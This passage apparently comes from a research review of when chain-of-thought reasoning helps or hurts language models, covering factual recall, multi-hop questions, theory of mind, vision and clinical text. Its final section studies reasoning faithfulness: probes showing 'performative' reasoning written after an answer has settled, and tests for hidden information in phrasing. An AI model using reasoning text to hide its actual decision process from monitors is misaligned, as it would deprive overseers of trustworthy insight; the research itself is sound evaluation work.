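The researchers tried to control for question difficulty by comparing runs on the same question. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones, using questions with at least ten runs of each kind. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, and they took a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts harm accuracy. But noise also lowers the slope. If underlying success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each question had only ten runs with true facts, noise alone would give a slope of 0.83. Many questions probably had more than ten such runs, which would make this effect smaller.

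Another of their results suggests that the difference within questions is much smaller than the overall gap. Among runs that recalled any facts, average accuracy was 30.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. Keeping only the runs whose facts were all true raised these averages to 31.3 and 59.8 per cent.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot reach

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact only if the fact is stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate facts that models haven't stored from facts they have stored but fail to recall. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each question.

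They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it without thinking when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, getting each one right more than half the time. Two questions were direct, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

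The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 26 to 34 per cent of all the facts. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not recalled without it.

For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20.1 points on facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from the most-visited ones. For GPT-5, thinking added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. These figures count facts gained with thinking but don't subtract any lost, so they slightly overstate the net effect.

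Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. For rare facts, this is true of the gain in percentage points but not of the share of failures recovered. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Thinking recovered 55 per cent of the missing rare facts and 73 per cent of the missing popular ones. The result for reversed questions depends less on the measure, since thinking recovered slightly more than 70 per cent of GPT-5's failures on reversed questions and about 70 per cent on direct ones.

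The researchers considered three ways in which thinking could produce these gains:

- Variety: the model gives more varied answers, so one of them is more likely to be right.
- Inference: the model works out the answer from other facts.
- Recall: the model finds a stored fact that it could not reach directly.

Variety can't be the main explanation. It should increase the number of questions a model gets right at least once, but not the number it gets right nearly every time, and both increased in most of the models trained to think.

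Inference is harder to rule out. If models were inferring the answers, thinking should also help with facts they had not encoded, but it recovered fewer than 20 per cent of those. However, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Chance may also contribute, because a fact just below the threshold can cross it in a second set of runs, and encoded facts are probably closer to the threshold than the others. The experiment doesn't prove that thinking works by aiding recall, but that is the most likely explanation, partly because the questions take only one step.

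In a separate experiment, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) also found that reasoning helped on factual questions. It compared three models reasoning normally with the same models forced to leave their reasoning blocks empty. The questions came from TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches.

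| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% | 25.9% → 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% | 71.6% → 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% | 65.5% → 64.9% |

The average gain on the two factual tests was 6.9 points. Part of it may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the format, because they were probably rarely trained to answer after an empty reasoning block. GPT-OSS-20B gained far more in mathematics. The other two models scored so well on MATH with an empty block that they probably wrote out their working after it.

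*Post-Reasoning* lists simple requests for facts among the tasks that gain little from thinking. Harder recall questions leave more room for improvement. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only a fifth of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly without thinking.

### Combining several facts

Models that answer directly have difficulty with questions that link several facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested models with reasoning off on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", keeping only those for which the model knew every individual fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of the questions that combined two facts and at most 12 per cent of those that combined four.

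The models did much better when the prompt stated the facts, combining two facts every time and three at least 94 per cent of the time. They did so even though the researchers gave every person and thing an invented name and added 16 misleading chains of facts. This suggests that reasoning could help by having models write down the facts they recall, which are easier to combine once they are in the text. The experiment had no condition with reasoning, so it shows how much room there is for improvement but not how much reasoning would improve the results.

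*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested models trained on invented facts. Models that failed to combine two of these facts when answering directly could combine them accurately when they wrote out the steps.

### What other people know and believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe or intend. In a typical test, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model has to predict where the owner will look for it.

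*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) compared Claude with thinking on and off. On the simplest stories, it scored 100 per cent in both conditions. On longer stories about what people think others believe, it scored 100 per cent with thinking and 92 per cent without. On 14 questions about stories with small changes designed to mislead, it averaged 71 per cent with thinking and 50 per cent without. De Haan and colleagues suggest that thinking makes an existing ability more reliable instead of adding a new one. However, the tests were very small, and graders judged the model's explanation from its reasoning when thinking was on but from a follow-up answer when it was off. This difference in scoring did not consistently favour either condition.

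In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models in a game that deducts points for talking. The model reads about people moving objects and leaving the room, then decides whether to tell someone what a container holds, ask someone, or pass. Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising that they themselves might have missed something. With reasoning, several recent models reached human level on that task too.

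This game resembles the symbolic task of tracking shuffled cards, since the model has to keep track of who knows what after each event. When Ackerman added events that changed what people knew, models without reasoning did worse, while adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect. Some of the gain on theory-of-mind tests may therefore come from tracking changes rather than from better social judgement.

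*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from three multiple-choice tests. Thinking raised both Qwen3 models' scores on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and lowered both on ToMATO, which uses conversations. On HiToM, which has up to four layers of belief about belief, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.8 to 48.1 per cent and raised Qwen3-32B's from 58.6 to 68.0.

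The limit of 2,048 output tokens probably caused some of the losses. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where that limit would cut off English text. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6 per cent, 15 points higher than with thinking off. They read this as evidence that long thinking does harm, but the score would also have risen if many of the original responses had run out of tokens before answering.

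### Law, planning and writing

In law, the effect of thinking depends on the task. On *BenGER* (2026), a test of applying German law to cases, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 3.5 points higher than the ordinary version on one set of questions and 4.1 points higher on another. It was still about 28 points behind the best systems on the first set. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that thinking usually makes models better at judging the quality of legal answers in Chinese. *ContractEval* (2025) found that thinking lowered the F1 score of most Qwen3 models at picking out risky clauses in contracts. F1 falls when a model misses relevant clauses or includes irrelevant ones.

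Outside law, the benefit of reasoning for judging answers also depends on difficulty. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a model compared chat responses with its thinking mode either on or off. On ordinary comparisons, both modes were right in 93.4 per cent of cases, which left little room for a gain. On hard ones, both were right in 56.3 per cent of cases, and only the thinking mode was right in another 22.5 per cent. Some of that 22.5 per cent would come from chance differences between single runs.

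Thinking also helps models plan. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), it improved Claude Opus 4.5's results and reduced the average number of turns from 16.9 to 12.5. *MobilityBench* (2026) reports that models planned routes better with thinking but used many more tokens. *TREK* (2026), a test of trip planning, warns that long deliberation can make a model deviate from the strict formats its tools require. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning well, because an agent with thinking off can still work step by step through its tool calls. Planning a trip within a budget and a timetable is also close to a symbolic task.

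Open-ended writing shows the smallest gains. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in Qwen3-8B. With thinking on, its scores rose from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench and from 71.9 to 72.2 on HelloBench, while its accuracy on MATH problems rose from 86.8 to 96.4 per cent. Leakage may hide part of the effect on writing, since Lei and colleagues found it heaviest in open-ended answers, at least in mathematics.

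Liu and colleagues found that models mostly plan when they reason about writing, and seldom check or revise their ideas as they do in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of drafts being criticized and revised, then used reinforcement learning to reward useful revisions. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. Most of the gain can't be credited to the new style of reasoning, because training on ordinary distilled examples followed by reinforcement learning raised the score to 80.2.

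### Why earlier experiments missed the gains on recall

In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning helped little on knowledge and commonsense questions. Their comparisons differed from the newer recall experiments: the models were prompted rather than trained to reason, most of the questions were multiple-choice, and many were easier.

Training is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think answered correctly more consistently when they thought. When prompted to reason, Gemma 3 models were more likely to answer correctly at least once but less likely to do so nearly every time. The two groups of models also differ in size and in other aspects of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training to reason.

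Ma and Hewitt provide further evidence that training matters. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already reasoned raised their factual scores by only 0.8 points on average. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions raised GPT-OSS-20B's TriviaQA score from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent and its Natural Questions score from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent. But the trained model often stated the right answer sooner, so it may have become better at guessing as well as at reasoning.

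The answer format clearly affects recall. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the models did worse without thinking on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. A model that can recognise an answer it can't produce has less to gain from thinking on a multiple-choice test. But this comparison used answers given without thinking, so it doesn't measure how the format changes the gain from thinking. Gong and colleagues provide more direct evidence for theory of mind. With thinking on, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B scored much higher on HiToM when the options were removed.

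Of the three differences, researchers have directly tested only difficulty, by comparing how much thinking helps on harder and easier recall questions. Thinking added more points on rare facts than on popular ones, but it recovered a smaller share of the rare facts that models missed without it. Difficulty can't fully explain the 2024 results, because the models got about a quarter of those questions wrong when they answered directly. A better test would ask for the same facts in both formats, using copies of one model with and without training to reason.

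## Where does reasoning leave answers unchanged or make them worse?

An average effect near zero can arise in three ways. With enough runs per question, researchers can distinguish them by how much the effect varies across questions and how much answers change, but not by average accuracy.

| What reasoning does | Average effect | Spread of true item effects | Answer change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every answer the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
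| Helps on some questions and hurts on others | 0 | Large | Large |
| Replaces wrong answers with other wrong answers | 0 | 0 | Large |

Unchanged answers are easiest to show when the model is nearly always right. If it gets 99 per cent of questions right both with and without reasoning, its answers can differ on at most 2 per cent of them, because two different answers can't both be correct. If it gets only 50 per cent right each time, its answers could differ on every question. Gemma4-31B scored almost perfectly on four of *SyntaxBench*'s character tasks in both modes, so thinking can have changed very few of its answers there.

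### Gains and losses on the same test

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, asking each question 25 times per condition. One prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, and the other told it to think step by step. For the five models not trained to reason, thinking step by step raised average accuracy by 4.4 to 13.5 points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant.

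However, the number of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times rose by 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change significantly for GPT-4o, and fell for the other three models, including a drop of 34 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes answers more variable and causes occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

These errors may be very rare, because a single mistake in 25 runs ends a perfect record. A model that answers a question correctly 97 per cent of the time has a 47 per cent chance of getting it right in all 25 runs. If accuracy on 64 questions fell from 100 to 97 per cent, about 34 of them would lose their perfect record, but average accuracy on the test would drop by only 1 point. An occasional answer that the scoring program couldn't read would have the same effect.

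The other three models were trained to reason. The step-by-step prompt raised scores by about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered them by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models normally reason before answering under either prompt, so the differences mostly reflect the effect of an extra instruction.

In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave two small models 6,828 multiple-choice questions from a school science test, with thinking on and off, and counted the gains and losses question by question.

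| Result | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right only with thinking on | 10.91% | 20.45% |
| Right only with thinking off | 1.05% | 7.50% |
| Right in both modes | 85.31% | 62.60% |
| Wrong in both modes | 2.72% | 9.45% |

Thinking thus appears to have turned 72 of Qwen's right answers and 512 of Hunyuan's into wrong ones. But the paper reports no repeated runs, and chance could explain all of these losses. A question that a model gets right half the time in either mode has a one-in-four chance of landing in each row of the table. If 30 per cent of the questions were like this for Hunyuan, they would account for all of its losses, which were 7.5 per cent of the questions. The table would then be consistent with thinking never harming Hunyuan's answers to the other 70 per cent, with 55 per cent always right, 13 per cent right only with thinking, and 2 per cent always wrong. For Qwen,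 only about 4 per cent of the questions would need to have these even odds.

Some of the losses are probably real, but single runs can't show how many. The net gains of 10 points for Qwen and 13 for Hunyuan are much more reliable.

Zhao and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the lost answers and found faults such as over-analysis and misapplied rules. These faults don't show that thinking caused the losses, because we would expect to find faults in the reasoning before most wrong answers, even those that were wrong by chance.

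Thinking helped much less when the prompt contained false information. With two misleading statements about the topic added, Qwen's gain from thinking shrank to 2.2 points and Hunyuan's became a loss of 1.1 points, probably because the models reasoned from the false statements. If so, these small averages combine many questions on which thinking still helped with many on which it led the model to a wrong answer.

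Reasoning can also help with some kinds of question and hurt on others. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where a literal reading gives the wrong answer. It could hurt on questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

### Different answers with the same accuracy

The survey experiment in *Synthetic Personalities* shows that predictions can change while accuracy stays almost the same. Three models predicted how 500 members of a German survey panel had answered 183 questions, based on the members' answers to up to 728 other questions. For questions with a numerical or ordered scale, close predictions earned partial credit.

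Suppose two people answered 3 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Predicting 4 for both misses each answer by one point, and so does predicting 2 and 6. Both pairs of predictions score 0.83, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. Predicting the most common answer also scores well on this measure. One model scored about 65 per cent with no information about the person.

Thinking raised the correlation between predicted and real answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, and had no clear effect on Ministral 3. Only the Gemma result compares the same model with and without thinking, since the other two compare separately trained versions. In the Gemma comparison, thinking also widened the spread of predictions. Unreadable answers can't explain these changes because they made up only 0.3 per cent of the expected responses. The changes help someone who wants to rank people,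 but not someone who only needs each prediction to be close to the real answer.

Accuracy can't be used to measure the effect of reasoning on questions with no single right answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines whether thinking leads models to read "some" literally, as "some and possibly all", where people usually understand "some but not all". For questions that do have a right answer, its plan is to attribute a drop in accuracy to truncation if the drop appears only under a capped token budget.

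### Tasks on which deliberation hurts people

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six of these tasks in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They predicted that reasoning would make models do worse on three of them, where they expected models to share the limitation that hurts people's performance.

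| Task | Measure | GPT-4o, direct → reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string follows the hidden rules behind 15 examples | Accuracy | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Pick out a person from five similar faces | Accuracy | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles from feedback | Passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

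The proposed explanation is that some information is hard to express in language. In each face problem, all the faces matched the same description of age, hair, eyes and so on, so describing them did not help to tell them apart. In the vehicle task, one feature predicted the label 80 per cent of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, and the prompt included the correct labels from earlier passes, so a model could look up the label by colour. When GPT-4o reasoned, it stopped improving at about eight vehicles out of ten, probably because it relied on the 80 per cent rule.

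Scoring failures are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's loss on the hidden rules, because more than a quarter of its reasoned answers would have to be unreadable. Six of the other seven models with a direct comparison also lost accuracy, by 2 to 9 points. The largest loss in the paper, 36.3 points, is less informative because it compares two different models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. On the face task, two of the six models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, both with and without reasoning, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

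Liu and colleagues expected reasoning to do no harm on three of their tasks. In one, models had to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. When the options were close, reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 42 to 6 per cent, but only because the model often failed to return an answer. Reasoning mostly helped the other models on this task.

The results on another of the three tasks, spotting contradictions between two statements, fit the theory less well. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 40 points on the two larger datasets, but lowered that of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 4 to 8 points. Tasks where deliberation hurts people are therefore a useful place to look for harm, but the effect on people doesn't reliably predict which models will do worse.

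These models all date from 2024, and nearly all reasoned only when prompted. A later paper, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), applied the finding about hidden rules to tests of unconscious bias, which may also depend on patterns learned without being stated. It found important limits to this analogy.

### Patterns in examples and letters in words

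*The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports a similar loss on tasks where a model has to infer a pattern from examples in the prompt. Models were consistently more accurate when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. The paper proposes that models are bad at stating the pattern in words, and that the reasoning text weakens their ability to follow it without stating it, because it puts distance between the examples and the answer.

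Models trained for long reasoning did no better on these tasks than ordinary models that answered directly, and sometimes did worse. The loss is therefore less likely to come from a lack of training in reasoning, though this comparison is again between different models.

*SyntaxBench* provides a cleaner test with a recent model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model had to classify each of 800 strings as a palindrome or not, with zero, one or four sample questions and answers in the prompt.

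| Samples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four samples, the reported statistics imply that the model got 55 strings right only with thinking off and two right only with thinking on. Chance would have split these strings about evenly. Every answer was readable, so failed parsing and truncation that left no answer can't explain the loss. Nearly all of it came from real palindromes, of which the model recognised 91 per cent with thinking off and 77 per cent with it on.

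*SyntaxBench* attributes the loss to reasoning that interferes with a task the model can already do, but that doesn't explain why thinking helped when the prompt had no samples. Perhaps the samples, which presumably showed bare answers, led the model to think less carefully. Researchers could check this by comparing the length of its reasoning with and without samples. The loss is real, but it occurred in one model with certain prompts, so it doesn't show that thinking generally hurts on palindromes.

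### Looking at pictures

When a question is about an image, the model has to reason in words about visual information. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 12 kinds of visual task. For the 14 models not specially trained to reason, it compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Task | Average change with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8% |
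| Visual grounding (locating what a phrase refers to) | −4.6% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |
| Mathematics | +6.1% |

On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, reasoning tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones, so model size accounts for some of the harm. Formatting might explain part of the loss on visual grounding, where the answer is usually a set of coordinates, but it is less likely to explain the loss on counting, where the answer is one number.

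Jin and colleagues suggest that models use the image less as they write. They split reasoning texts into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where a model rechecked the image and where it rechecked its argument. Models rechecked the image steadily less often as the text went on, but rechecked their argument most often in the middle. Their internal attention also shifted from the image to their own text. However, these measurements come mainly from mathematical and logical problems, and reasoning improved the average score in mathematics. Reduced use of the image may explain the losses in counting and grounding, but it doesn't always outweigh the benefits of reasoning.

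Other studies find losses on visual tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities* (2026) reports consistent losses for 16 models on 13 tests of spatial reasoning. When the researchers removed the image, the models still described visual details, which they must have guessed from the text. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* finds that reasoning helps with logical inference, but that longer reasoning may gradually weaken a model's grasp of the image. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that chain of thought often did worse than direct answers on questions about medical images, where the important signs can be subtle. They suggest that chain of thought compounds early mistakes about what the image shows.

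### Reading clinical notes

The broadest evidence of harm comes from medical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, such as diagnosing a disease or extracting details from a patient's record. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models, including GPT-4o, which fell from 44.2 to 40.7. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points. The losses persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts for four of the models.

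They attribute the harm to errors that build up in long reasoning and to reasoning that strays from the details of the case. In the four models they examined, the loss was greater on questions that led to longer reasoning. But length is a post-treatment variable, and the reasoning may run long because it has already gone wrong. The same problem applies to the link Gong and colleagues found between long thinking and failure in theory-of-mind tasks.

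Parsing failures could explain much of the loss. Many of the tasks require answers with an exact structure. GPT-4o's score fell by 8 per cent of its original value, and unreadable answers would account for that whole loss if they made up 8 per cent of its reasoned answers and none of its direct ones. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid answers more than 90 per cent of the time when reasoning, which suggests that some models did not.

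The comparison also includes many models that were trained to reason and would reason under either prompt. The study lists separate scores for six Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, which allows a more direct test of reasoning.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking off, "step by step" | Thinking on | Thinking on, "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
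| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, turning thinking on raised the scores of all six Qwen3 models on clinical text by 1.7 to 6.1 points, so reasoning helps at least these models on this task. Adding the step-by-step instruction lowered the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, including all six with thinking on. The instruction may have made the final answers longer and harder to score. The harm seems to come from a particular combination of model and prompt, as with the small Qwen coding model that did worse with chain-of-thought prompting.

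## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

The experiments so far compare a model's answer after all of its reasoning with its answer after none. Researchers can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and see what it would answer. On many multiple-choice questions, a model stopped before its first sentence of reasoning already gives the same answer it would give at the end. In multi-step arithmetic, the model usually reaches its final answer only as it writes the steps.

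### Cutting the reasoning short

Forced answering means ending a model's reasoning early and making it answer at once:

1. Let the model reason and answer as usual, and save the text.
2. Cut the reasoning before its first sentence, after its first, after its second, and so on.
3. At each cut, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "The answer is".
4. Record the answer the model gives.
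5. Plot how often it matches the final answer against how much of the reasoning the model had.

The table gives illustrative curves for two questions.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Which of five cards is on top after 12 shuffles? | 20% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 100% |

The model can name the capital from the start, but it can only guess the card until late in its reasoning. The area over the curve is the average share of forced answers that differ from the final one. It is 0.01 for the capital and 0.64 for the card.

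These curves measure agreement with the final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two options and happens to settle on one while writing, agreement will rise from about 50 to 100 per cent, even though the reasoning makes the answer no more accurate.

### The original tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests. They used 100 reasoning texts per question, most of them three to six sentences long.

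| Test | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
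| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 per cent of the time on the three science tests. ARC Easy left hardly any room for change, since the model was right 96 per cent of the time with or without reasoning. On LogiQA, which has the second-largest area, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

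Lanham and colleagues also put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there, and the tests ranked in nearly the same order. When they reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against the model hiding information in its phrasing. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly.

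Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate experiment with addition problems, models changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sums were easier. As *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out, these models came from a single proprietary family, so the pattern may not hold for other families.

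Some of this has changed since 2023. Greenblatt's tests showed that several recent models do gain from filler. The filler test is also different now. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole text with a single "..." because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. The biggest change is that models trained to reason write much longer texts, so more of the text could come after the answer has settled.

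### Reading the answer from inside the model

An answer probe is a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on runs whose final answers they know, then test it on new questions. Unlike forced answering, a probe doesn't interrupt the model.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning: a probe, forced answers, and a reader. The reader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text so far and named an answer only if the text pointed to one. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond.

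On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that its activations already indicate with confidence. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers were much less accurate at first, and all three methods improved gradually.

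To put a number on this, they compared how fast accuracy rises over the course of the text.

| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answers against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences in slope, not gaps in accuracy. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80 to 95 per cent over the whole text and the reader's rises from 40 to 95, the rises are 15 and 55 points, so the difference in slope is 0.40. If the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the reader throughout, the difference would be zero. The figure of 0.012 therefore means that the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate on R1's GPQA answers, though the probe may still have been ahead. The contrast between the tests is much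 weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA figures are about half as large as its MMLU-Redux figures.

The probe may exaggerate the contrast, because Boppana and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Redux and applied it to GPQA without retraining. For R1, the probe's accuracy, averaged over the text, was 88 per cent on MMLU-Redux and 68 per cent on GPQA. A poorly fitting probe would make answers seem to form later than they do. But forced answers, which require no training, show the same contrast.

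A probe might also work out the answer itself from information the model has not yet combined. To check for this, the researchers trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. But no probe could predict random labels for new questions, so this result shows only that the probe can't succeed by memorising. The forced answers are again the better evidence, because they come from the model.

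Model size also matters. The probe's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55 per cent for a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 73 per cent for one with 32 billion and 88 per cent for the full model, which has 671 billion. In the smallest version, its accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the text. So a small model may need to reason through a question that a large model answers from memory. However, the smaller versions are Qwen models trained to imitate R1, so they differ from it in more than size.

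Doubt expressed in the text was somewhat related to the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 R1 responses, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident from start to finish, and those responses contained fewer than half as many instances of backtracking or reconsideration per step as the others. However, individual instances didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

### Answers that form during the reasoning

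Arithmetic shows the opposite pattern. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt included worked examples, so the models wrote out "B = 5" and "A = 1 + 5" before answering 6. The researchers trained probes to read each variable's value at every position and tested them on equations that had not appeared in training.

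The probes read the value of A correctly in 18 to 26 per cent of cases before the written steps began, depending on the model, and in at least 93 per cent during the steps. Even B, which takes one addition, was readable beforehand in only 29 to 67 per cent of cases. The models can clearly add 2 and 3 in one go, since they do so when they write "B = 5", but they seem to leave the sum until they reach that step.

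Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. They kept the written steps the same and replaced the states at one equation with those from a different problem. Replacing states in the later written steps often made the model give the other problem's answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect. The answer therefore depended on the steps rather than on a value the model had stored while reading the question. The test can't show how the question influences the answer by shaping the steps, because the researchers held the text of the steps fixed.

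In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between more ordinary tasks. They forced an answer before the first sentence of reasoning and after every sentence. The table shows the share of questions on which the answer never changed.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 99% | 87% |
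| Writing a search query | 54% | 60% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 59% | 68% | 56% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19% | 31% | 10% |

The paper reports that answers changed in only 32 per cent of Qwen3-4B's queries overall, with a range from about 2 per cent for tools to 81 per cent for mathematics. Format accounts for some of the difference, since a guess among four options will match the final answer more often than a guessed number will. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) support the tool result. They could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool.

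### The point of commitment

An answer can also settle partway through the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on tests of mathematics, logic and science. They recorded the model's confidence in its answer each time and looked for the sentence that raised it most. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

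For Gemma 4, the largest jump in confidence came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens, depending on the test. For GPT-OSS-20B, it came after 43 to 68 per cent. Every curve has a largest jump, so finding one doesn't prove that an answer has settled. Better evidence is that confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

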